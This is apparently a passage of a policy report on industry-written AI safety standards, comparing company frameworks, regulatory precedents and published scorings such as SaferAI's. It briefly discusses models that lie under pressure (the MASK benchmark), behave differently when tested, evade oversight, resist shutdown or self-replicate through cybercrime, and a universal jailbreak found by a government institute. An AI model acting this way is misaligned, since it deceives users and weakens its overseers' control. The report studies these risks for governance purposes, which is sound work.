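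Nobody has said what enforcement powers the AI authority would have. Unless a government or a large group of customers required membership, a developer could leave the authority and keep releasing models. The companies would be copying FINRA's funding and closeness to industry without the legal compulsion that makes FINRA a regulator.

Even with the SEC's backing, FINRA has trouble staying independent. Public governors must outnumber industry ones on its board, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board moves away from public priorities. It also compares industry-funded testing to credit ratings paid for by the issuers being rated, an arrangement that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes letting AI companies pay for shared testing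 equipment but not for writing the standards.

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) opposes a federal AI regulator because a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 left the president in control of every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. He prefers a precedent from accounting. In 1973 the accounting profession set up its own international standards committee, which he calls a "club" for its first quarter of a century. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 its standard-setting board separated from the industry that paid for it, and its members left their firms to work full-time. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has had a veto only over who sits on the board.

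This may be the best model for people who distrust both the companies and the White House. It also depended on a regulator that could withhold recognition. Public authorities can influence an AI standard without drafting it, as long as the companies need their recognition.

### The June 2026 executive order

In this case officials did the drafting. Dataconomy's *White House explores oversight rules for new AI models* (2026) relays a report that representatives of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI attended a White House meeting in late April about reviewing models before release. The administration was also forming a working group of technology leaders and government representatives. The meeting shows that the companies had early access, but officials planning to review models would have had good reason to consult the people who build them.

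Trump was due to sign an AI executive order in May, but he postponed it. The testing it called for was already voluntary by then. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports, citing Politico, that Sacks told Trump the vetting would work like a licensing regime in practice and slow down releases. Sacks also feared that a later administration might make it compulsory. By Politico's account, a single phone call from Sacks led Trump to cancel the signing on the day of the ceremony. An outsider could not have told from a list of formal participants who was able to block the order.

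The draft provided for a 90-day review, but after industry pushback the June order provided for only 30 days. This is much better evidence of industry influence than a guest list, because the text changed the way companies wanted after they objected. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) describes a wider pattern in which proposals for binding review became voluntary after contact with industry, which makes the change less likely to be a coincidence.

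The shorter, thirty-day period could still be defensible. METR, the independent evaluator, spent a month this spring testing unreleased models at four developers at once, so thirty days is enough for some serious work. The companies also wanted different things. Zuckerberg wrote in August that delaying releases by even a month would put America's lead over China at significant risk, while Google's own proposal allowed for a review of that length. To show capture by Carpenter's test, a critic would have to explain why the public needed the other sixty days and show that the companies knew it. The more serious weakness seems to be that the review is voluntary, so a developer can avoid it whatever its length.

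### How the EU Code came about

The drafting of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is better documented. The code explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting groups, and nearly a thousand participants joined, including companies, academics and campaign groups. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text appeared in July 2025.

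Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks lobbying, and its German counterpart LobbyControl alleged in April 2025 that developers had privileged access. Developers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs. Other participants mostly had large online meetings, where they could submit questions and vote for the ones they wanted answered.

The Commission had announced the workshops openly, explaining that the code was mainly addressed to developers and promising minutes to all participants. The AI Act supports this reasoning, because it lets the Commission's AI Office invite developers to take part in drawing up a code, while other groups "may support the process". The unequal access was therefore lawful, and it began in the legislation rather than as a secret favour from the chairs. It still put other groups at a disadvantage, because someone who can explain an objection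 to the drafter in a small meeting has a better chance of persuading them than someone whose question competes with hundreds of others.

Comparing the drafts is a more precise test. Under the second draft, developers had to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they could choose to consider. Critics blamed lobbying, but there was also a legal argument for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the most capable models' abilities, and much weaker systems can discriminate too. To decide between these explanations, an outsider would need the companies' written comments and the workshop minutes as well as the drafts.

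No company had a formal veto over the code. If the code was inadequate, the Commission could refuse to approve it and write common rules itself. Meta declined to sign the final text but was still subject to the Act. A developer therefore gained less by leaving than it would by leaving a purely private scheme, so the chairs had some freedom to go against companies' wishes.

### The case for industry-led standards

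Defenders of industry-led standards have a serious argument. Developers know their own models best, and the Council on Foreign Relations concedes that expertise in testing them has increasingly moved into private companies. AI tests go out of date quickly, and a private body can revise a rule in weeks, while legislation may take years. Gadinis adds that companies have often built working institutions before governments acted. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and the company once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. He argues that the EU's AI Act largely copied structures the firms had already built.

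The knowledge gap is a better reason to consult developers than to let them decide, because outsiders can learn a lot when they have access. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request. But outsiders mostly have no right to that access, which companies grant one release at a time. Speed also has a drawback, since a body with no supervisor can weaken a rule as quickly as it can strengthen one. FINRA, by contrast, has to submit a rule change to the SEC, which takes time.

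The history of nuclear power offers better support. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants, rates them and confronts poor performers in front of their peers. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) credits the institute with greatly improving how the industry ran its reactors. The utilities were motivated by the risk that another accident at any one plant could have ruined them all. AI developers have a similar reason to worry about their least careful rival.

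Rees also shows the limits of peer pressure. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's managers did not fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticism to the owner's board, and senior executives left. The institute had diagnosed the problem well, but it needed a public body that could close a reactor. The industry's insurer also helped by requiring its members to belong to the institute.

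The Commercial Aviation Safety Team brought airlines, manufacturers and unions together with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the late 1990s. They studied accident data, agreed on the most useful changes and mostly adopted them voluntarily. The FAA says that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Better aircraft and other reforms probably account for some of that. The team's other members also worked under the FAA, which certifies aircraft and can ground them, while a separate public agency investigated crashes and published the causes.

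Involving a regulator was not always enough. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Delegating the work drew on Boeing's knowledge, but it also left the agency with too little understanding of a flight-control system that Boeing had an interest in playing down.

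These cases suggest that industry bodies can raise safety a good deal when their members fear a shared disaster and a public authority can stop the dangerous activity. AI developers plausibly fear such a disaster, but the planned authority has no equivalent of the nuclear regulator behind it. Its companies would be trying to stop dangerous activity by agreement, which the utilities could not do at Peach Bottom.

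### Seats for governments and civil society

The companies also took the idea of a standards body to the G7 at its June 2026 summit in Evian. Hassabis proposed an American-led body that would cooperate closely with other democracies, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments not to "splinter". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the offer self-serving, because companies profit from one set of rules worldwide, but recommends accepting it if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable.

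*Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, by Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, discusses how to make AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want civil society represented in the rules. One argument for public seats is that they would widen the range of subjects drafters consider. Brookings says technical standards seldom deal with a technology's effects on the people who depend on it, and it would add rules on competition, access to computing power and audits of company conduct. Developers writing standards on their own would have little reason to raise most of these subjects.

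Brookings takes its examples of enforcement from finance. Countries that ignore the Financial Action Task Force's standards on money laundering risk being blacklisted, and national regulators enforced the Basel III rules on bank capital. Both examples show that jointly written standards can be enforced. But governments and central banks wrote these standards, and campaign groups had no vote, so the examples support the condition about enforcement much better than the one about civil society.

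The Forest Stewardship Council is a closer precedent for civil society's role. Groups there had equal votes, but poor groups lacked the staff to use them. A campaign group on an AI board would face a greater disadvantage, because it would need access to confidential test results and someone able to interpret them. Public members would therefore need their own technical staff, paid with money the companies could not withdraw.

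The public members would not need control of every decision. A charter could let the companies tighten a rule immediately but require the public members' consent to loosen one. This would preserve most of the speed that defenders of private standards value and give the public members a veto where industry pressure is most likely to do harm.

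## Which harms, models and companies it covers

Whoever drafts a standard also decides what to leave out, and readers notice a vague clause more easily than a missing one. To find the gaps, an outsider needs a list of subjects from a source other than the company. The outsider can put each subject in a table and mark whether the standard covers it fully, partly or not at all.

The list should cover four things: kinds of harm, stages of a model's life (training, use inside the company, release and later changes), the companies that have to comply, and the people the standard protects. A standard that covers many kinds of harm can still be narrow if it applies only after release, or only to disasters that kill thousands.

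### An outside list of harms

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the four risks that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must always assess. They are attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

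The Code's list is not wholly independent of the industry. Developers had easier access to its drafters than campaign groups did, and the third draft made large-scale illegal discrimination an optional subject. An outsider can restore it to the list. It also helps to split two of the Code's risks into separate rows, because some companies cover only half of them. One split separates nuclear and radiological weapons from chemical and biological ones. The other separates automated AI research from loss of control, where the Code places it. This makes seven harms.

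### What the frameworks cover

In December 2025, eleven of the twelve company policies in METR's survey named biological or chemical weapons as a risk. The exception was Cohere's framework, which dealt with malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, and concentrated on risks to the company's business customers. Ten policies named cyberattacks, although Anthropic's listed them only as a subject for investigation. METR also counts automated AI research among the most common subjects, but only six policies listed it as a separate risk. Meta considered it only as something that could increase a model's other abilities.

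Far fewer companies covered the other harms. Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI named loss of control or misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Magic, a small American developer, covered a model that copies itself and funds its own operation through cybercrime. Only Google DeepMind and Nvidia listed manipulation, and only Cohere and Nvidia listed illegal discrimination. None of the twelve listed job losses, invasions of privacy or harm to users' mental health.

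The near-agreement on weapons and cyberattacks is some evidence that these risks deserve attention, but it is weaker evidence than twelve independent judgments would be, because companies read each other's frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing risks and that some of its reports parallel Anthropic's. If one company leaves out a harm, others may copy the omission.

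### Broad preambles and narrow definitions

A framework's preamble is a poor guide to its scope. OpenAI's opens with the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A footnote on the same page then limits severe harm to events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. To become one of the categories that OpenAI tracks most closely, a risk must also meet five criteria:

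1. There is a plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm.
2. OpenAI can measure the ability.
3. The harm would be severe by its definition.
4. Nobody could do the same thing with the tools available in 2021.
5. People would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

Three categories remain: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The fifth criterion narrows the list considerably by excluding harms that build up slowly and that society could still put right, however many people suffer in the meantime.

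OpenAI uses a much lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. This framework counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in one incident. An accident that killed 500 people would therefore meet this threshold but not the higher one. This framework, too, has headings that are broader than their contents. Its category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has three tiers of danger, but the two higher tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. There are no tiers under the heading for manipulation.

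Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with the aim that its models do the world more good than harm. Its commitments concern catastrophic risks, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". One threshold covers automated research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research. The company says this is easier to assess and could speed up progress in all the other fields. Starting there is reasonable, but an outsider should assess the company on what it tests today, not on every field the threshold covers.

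The Seoul commitments narrow in the same way. In a single sentence, companies promise to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", but only "as appropriate" before and during training.

Where the 2023 White House commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2. Those promises therefore didn't cover the models people were already using. This limit makes some sense for dangers that only a stronger model would bring, but much less for faked images, since less powerful models can also produce convincing fakes.

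### Scoring two companies

The table below applies the check to the voluntary policies of Anthropic (July 2026) and OpenAI (April 2025). A policy gets one point for each subject it covers with a threshold or firm duty, half a point for each it names without a threshold or covers only in some cases, and zero for each it omits. Which companies must be covered is discussed later, because each policy binds only the company that wrote it.

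| Line | Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Chemical and biological weapons | 1 | 1 |
| Harm | Nuclear and radiological weapons | 0 | ½ |
| Harm | Cyberattacks | 0 | 1 |
| Harm | Automated AI research | 1 | 1 |
| Harm | Loss of control | 1 | ½ |
| Harm | Manipulation | 0 | 0 |
| Harm | Large-scale illegal discrimination | 0 | 0 |
| Stage | Training | ½ | ½ |
| Stage | Internal use | ½ | ½ |
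| Stage | Release | 1 | 1 |
| Stage | Later changes | 1 | 1 |
| People | Victims of a disaster that kills thousands | 1 | 1 |
| People | Victims of a disaster that kills just over fifty | 0 | 0 |
| People | Users harmed one at a time | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic scores 7 out of 14, with 3 points for harms, 3 for stages and 1 for people. OpenAI scores 8, with 4 points for harms, 3 for stages and 1 for people.

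The half points involve judgment. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons as "research categories", along with abilities such as resisting shutdown and undermining safeguards. It promises to study these categories and sometimes to account for them in its safeguards, but it sets no thresholds for them. OpenAI's duties for training depend mainly on whether a model has reached, or seems likely to reach, the company's highest danger level. Anthropic's plan to log and check its development work falls under its threshold for automated research.

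A one-point difference means very little, especially as the table weights every subject equally. The table is more useful for seeing which subjects each company scores zero on. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, though OpenAI does, and OpenAI has only research categories for misaligned systems, for which Anthropic has a threshold.

The order of the two companies reverses if the outsider includes the documents they wrote to comply with the law. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework under Senate Bill 53 that covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats. Those two harms, together with the law's lower threshold of fifty people, bring Anthropic's score to 10. OpenAI's legal framework adds half a point for manipulation and one for the lower threshold, for a total of 9½.

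So an outsider should score both the voluntary and the legal documents, but separately. Scoring only the voluntary policies would underestimate how much the companies now cover, while a combined score would credit the companies for choices that legislators made.

OpenAI's column may soon be out of date. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which mostly dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

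### Companies without a framework

An outsider assessing an agreement among companies also has to count who is missing. All twelve companies in METR's survey are among the twenty Seoul signatories, which promised to publish safety frameworks. An earlier edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* mentions that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents. That leaves six signatories for which METR listed nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Mistral has since signed the EU Code, which requires it to write a framework but not always to publish all of it.

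The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared eight developers in late 2025 and found no public framework from Zhipu (now called Z.ai), DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed the Seoul commitments, so they did not break them. But all three companies release models that anyone can download, and a developer cannot recall a downloaded model that turns out to be dangerous. A standard that leaves these companies out may therefore cover less of the risk than the share of companies that signed it suggests.

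### Use inside the company before release

Internal use is the hardest boundary to draw. Employees may work with a model for months before any customer sees it, and in that time somebody could steal it, or it could get round its controls or interfere with the training of its successor. A standard that begins at release covers none of this, but one that covered every experiment would have companies writing safety reports about thousands of failed or trivial models. Drafters therefore have to decide which internal models to cover.

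Since 2025 several developers have brought some models used only inside the company into scope. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to "significant agents deployed only internally" if they are a substantial advance in capability. (An agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself.) Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research. Senate Bill 53, which California adopted the same month, requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. OpenAI's legal framework follows that wording closely and covers internal models only "in some cases".

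Anthropic now includes an internal model in its published risk reports if it decides that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already reported. The reports must include any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses such an increased risk. Chemical and biological risks alone do not bring an internal model into scope. If an unreleased model could help an employee make a pathogen but was no better at research or sabotage than its predecessor, Anthropic would not have to report on it until release.

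Events in 2026 made internal use harder to ignore. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached OpenAI's critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company responded by introducing safeguards earlier and increasing monitoring during development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, said the requirements vary with the level of risk.

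OpenAI then addressed earlier stages of a model's development. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats research, internal use and release as separate stages with their own safeguards. Both documents extend the scope substantially, but OpenAI describes the September proposals as initial guidelines that it is still turning into a framework, so it does not yet get a full point for training.

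An outsider can check any company's position by asking which rules apply on the first day employees use a new model. If the rules depend on whether the company considers the model "significant", the standard only partly covers internal use.

### Focus or avoidance

Companies have a good argument for keeping their lists of harms short. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons takes specialists and time, and a framework that treated thirty harms alike might test all of them badly. OpenAI says that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". Anthropic leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects. Existing law also covers some of the omitted harms. For example, American companies may not discriminate by race or sex in hiring, whether a manager or a model makes the decision.

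An omission looks more like avoidance if covering the harm would be a heavy burden on the company and no law or other binding rule already covers it. The Marine Stewardship Council's omission of most labour abuses fits the first condition, because it left them out for fear of losing members. If the burden would be light, or a law already deals with the harm, the company more likely left it out to keep the commitment focused.

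By this test, OpenAI seems to have left out nuclear weapons to focus on other harms. It points out that the necessary expertise is classified, that fissile material is hard to get and that nobody can study nuclear risks fully outside a classified setting. OpenAI would lose little business by adding a nuclear threshold.

Anthropic's missing threshold for cyberattacks is less clear-cut. Models that are good at finding software flaws are valuable, so restricting them could be expensive. But Californian law requires Anthropic to address cyberattacks, and in June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would make the largest developers test for offensive cyber operations. A company trying to avoid the subject would be unlikely to propose such a law.

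Job losses meet both conditions, because developers earn money from automating work and few laws stop them. But a safety framework may be the wrong place to deal with unemployment, which depends on taxes, training and the decisions of thousands of employers. The test works best for harms that a developer could substantially reduce by changing its own models.

Manipulation is such a harm, and it is the most suspicious gap in the table. Reducing it might require a company to make a chatbot less persuasive or less engaging, and customers may like those qualities. Senate Bill 53 does not list manipulation among its catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans some manipulative techniques, and the Code requires signatories to assess the risk. Elsewhere, people depend heavily for protection on usage policies that the companies can rewrite.

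The companies say they don't yet know how to test for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better against influence campaigns than testing beforehand, and the Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic, in its earlier policy, called persuasion "not yet sufficiently understood". This is plausible, because a campaign's effect depends on its audience and on how its messages spread, which a laboratory test cannot easily reproduce. But Google DeepMind faces the same difficulty and has still written an exploratory threshold for manipulation, which suggests that the others could at least define the danger, even if they cannot yet measure it well.

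## How demanding its thresholds and duties are

A framework can name a danger without requiring the company to do much about it. To find out how much a duty demands, an outsider can ask what triggers it, who measures whether the trigger has been met, what must then happen, and which discretionary clauses let the company decide whether the duty applies. Such clauses include words like "may" or "where appropriate", or an exception based on what rivals do.

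Fairtrade's living-wage rule for textiles does well on these questions. An auditor can tell whether a company has triggered it by comparing payslips with a published figure, and a company that misses the six-year deadline has little excuse. The Seoul commitments also carry a firm consequence, since a company must hold back a model whose risks it cannot control. But each company also controls what triggers that consequence, so it can avoid it.

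### Three parts of stringency

For years, scholars disagreed about whether competing private standards pushed each other up or down. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, found that many of them had measured different things and called them all stringency. They separated three:

- Scope is the range of issues on which a standard has rules.
- Prescriptiveness is how far those rules impose specific, compulsory requirements.
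- Performance levels are how much the rules demand, such as the largest area a company may clear of trees at once.

They then compared two American forest schemes, the Forest Stewardship Council and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016. The American Forest & Paper Association had founded the Initiative as a more industry-friendly alternative to the Council. Such schemes regulate about a third of the country's commercially harvested timberland.

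The two schemes covered much the same issues throughout, and both added carbon emissions in 2010, so a reader who only counted topics would have rated them as nearly equal. But the industry scheme often used similar language without the costly compulsory thresholds. In 2016, for example, both had a rule on indigenous peoples' rights. The council required companies to obtain free, prior and informed consent, while the industry scheme required a written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect those rights.

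The Sustainable Forestry Initiative became more prescriptive through a series of small revisions, and on some issues it was more prescriptive than the Forest Stewardship Council. The council's requirements grew faster, so Judge-Lord and colleagues call the pattern "upwardly divergent". This doesn't fit the expectation that industry schemes race to the bottom. But the industry scheme's new requirements were less likely to cost firms money, and many may have benefited them. Judge-Lord and colleagues consider this consistent with the hypothesis that industry-backed schemes favour ways of becoming stricter that cost firms less. An outsider should therefore credit a company for tightening a rule, but also check how much the change cost it.

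The Sustainable Forestry Initiative, the industry scheme, draws less of a contrast between the two standards. Its *Comparing SFI and FSC Certification Standards* describes both as a mixture of prescriptive and outcomes-based rules, and explains that an outcomes-based approach ensures that organisations have "a process in place to achieve specified objectives". A company could have such a process and miss its objectives every year. AI frameworks also contain many duties that require a process rather than a result, including duties to review, assess and consider.

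Judge-Lord and colleagues could compare most of the performance levels only in words, so they could not add them up. The same difficulty arises in AI, where "meaningful" help and "heightened" risk have no common unit, but prescriptiveness is easier to score.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed scoring comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them and setting limits, applying safeguards, and governing the people who make the decisions.

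Each framework received a score on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Commitments worded "we may consider" scored lower than those worded "we will". Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two more reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so a company can dispute a score by pointing to a passage it thinks they misread.

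Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

| Dimension | Median | Highest company | Best existing clauses combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
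| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Companies did fairly well at explaining how they decide whether a model goes ahead, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They did much worse at stating how much risk they would accept. No company had a full risk tolerance, which combines a size of harm with a probability, for example no more than a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gave a size but no probability.

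Commitments to halt development when safeguards prove insufficient were also weak, with no company scoring above 50%. Under xAI's policy, for instance, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it judges that the risk is material and unjustifiable. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

### What the best existing clauses add up to

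The last column of the table is evidence against the common excuse that nobody could reasonably promise more. Stelling and colleagues took the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combined these scores using the study's weights. The result, which they call the peer ceiling, is 54%. A company would get this score if it copied the best clause on every subject from its competitors.

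The gap between 18% and 54% is therefore a weakness that some competitor has shown to be avoidable, at least on paper. No company has shown that it can write the commitments needed to get from 54% to 100%, so not knowing how is a much better excuse for lacking them.

In governance, the typical company is 55 points below the peer ceiling, and the ceiling is only 25 points below a perfect score. In risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, the typical company is only 22 points below the ceiling, but the ceiling is 61 points below a perfect score. The companies' argument that the science is immature is therefore fairly convincing for thresholds but unconvincing for governance, because a company doesn't need new science to set up a risk committee. G42, an Emirati developer, scored 90% for its committee, while nine of the other eleven companies scored zero.

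Taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion favours scores that were mistakenly generous, so the true ceiling is probably a little lower. A clause that suits one company may suit another badly. Still, most of the top-scoring clauses look compatible. A company could together adopt G42's committee, Anthropic's anonymous reporting channel and Naver's schedule of testing every three months or whenever performance has grown sixfold.

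A bigger concern is that some promises require little of the companies that make them. A developer whose models are nowhere near dangerous can promise to stop when they become dangerous and expect never to have to. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues class as leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). An outsider who wants to show that a leading developer could have done better should preferably compare it with another leading developer.

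### Who chose the criteria

SaferAI set the assessment's criteria, which it derived from an earlier paper that adapted practices from nuclear power, aviation and other high-risk industries to AI. That paper's lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the assessment. A developer could object that those industries had decades of accidents to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%.

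The weights reflect the researchers' view of what matters, except that the four dimensions count equally. If governance had zero weight, OpenAI would lead with about 33%, Anthropic would fall to 29%, and G42 would drop from third place to fifth. The median would be 16% and the peer ceiling 47%. The ranking at the top therefore depends too much on the weights to be given much importance, but the large gap between typical practice and the best existing clauses remains even after this drastic change.

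A more important limitation is that the study scores whether a commitment exists, but mostly not how good it is. A company could earn high marks for a precise threshold set so high that a dangerous model would never reach it. In Judge-Lord's terms, the study measures prescriptiveness much better than performance levels. It also covers policies as they stood in 2025, including the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

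### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent measure and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute convened seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, to grade nine companies in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. Each expert could weigh the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

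| Company | SaferAI, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two rank these five companies in almost the same order, differing only on Google DeepMind and Meta, which were one percentage point apart in SaferAI's scores. Both found that companies rarely give numerical thresholds and leave too much to their own executives. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute made its own judgments for the index but used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence.

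The judges seem to have been more lenient about the level, since a B- sounds better than 34%. They were also generous in giving Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- each, partly for signing commitments and partly for having safety teams, although neither company had published a framework. Those two grades don't help a reader who wants to know what a company has bound itself to do.

A reviewer objected that all the developers with frameworks need not apply their rules strictly when competitors don't follow similar practices. Companies have a reason for such exceptions, since a developer that holds back alone may lose business without making anyone safer. But if every company measures its risk against its rivals, one company's lower standard gives the others an excuse to lower theirs, which can weaken a whole industry's rules without any company editing its framework.

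### xAI's numerical limits

Averages can't show whether a particular threshold would stop a dangerous model, so an outsider has to read some thresholds closely. The 30 December 2025 version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* is a natural place to start because it contained numbers. For the risk of losing control of a model, xAI's condition for deployment was a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

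MASK is a public test of whether a model will knowingly contradict its own beliefs under pressure. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems* describes its more than 1,000 public examples, which cover settings such as professional communication and the reporting of statistics. The tester asks a model a question neutrally to learn what it believes, then pressures it to lie and compares the answers.

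The trigger is clear. Outsiders with access to the model can run the public part of the test themselves, so they don't have to rely entirely on xAI's measurements. The consequence is also clear, because a model that fails does not meet the condition for deployment, and the sentence contains no discretionary clause.

The threshold is lenient, because a model that lied in 49 per cent of the tests would pass, and xAI did not explain why it chose half. The test also has little to do with the danger. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post about the framework's first final version, Zach Stein-Perlman of the rating site AI Lab Watch argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That may be slightly harsh, because a model that lies readily would be harder to supervise, but a model could tell the truth about sales figures and still resist being shut down.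 xAI itself warned that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

xAI used discretion even though its rule had no clause allowing it to. According to Stein-Perlman's post, a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9 per cent, well over the limit, but xAI released it anyway. The company's reasons may be good ones. It reasoned that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant.

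xAI's other number was better chosen. A model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. This at least tests something close to the feared harm. (Stelling and colleagues, who scored an earlier version, wrote that no company had set a measurable limit on its safeguards, so it pays to read the text before relying on a low score.) But the questions were internal, and outsiders could not repeat the test. One in twenty may also be less strict than it sounds. If a model answered 4 per cent of the time, and each rewording of a question were an independent attempt, somebody who tried seventeen wordings would have an even chance of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a failure rate means little without an assumption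 about how hard people will try.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, drops both numbers. It contains no honesty limit and no other numerical threshold for accepting a risk. xAI promises to proceed only if it determines that a model's risks are acceptable, and its decision will reflect "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The framework refers to risk tiers for each category but does not include them. It covers more than the old framework because it adds harmful manipulation, but an outsider can no longer use it to predict which model xAI would hold back.

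### OpenAI's "High" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets a qualitative "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in the subject.

The word "meaningful" makes this trigger vague. Suppose novices with 2021 tools complete 10 per cent of the steps in a harmless practice task, and novices with the model complete 20 per cent. The model has doubled their success rate, but they still fail at four out of five steps. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether that improvement is meaningful, and the definition would not settle their disagreement.

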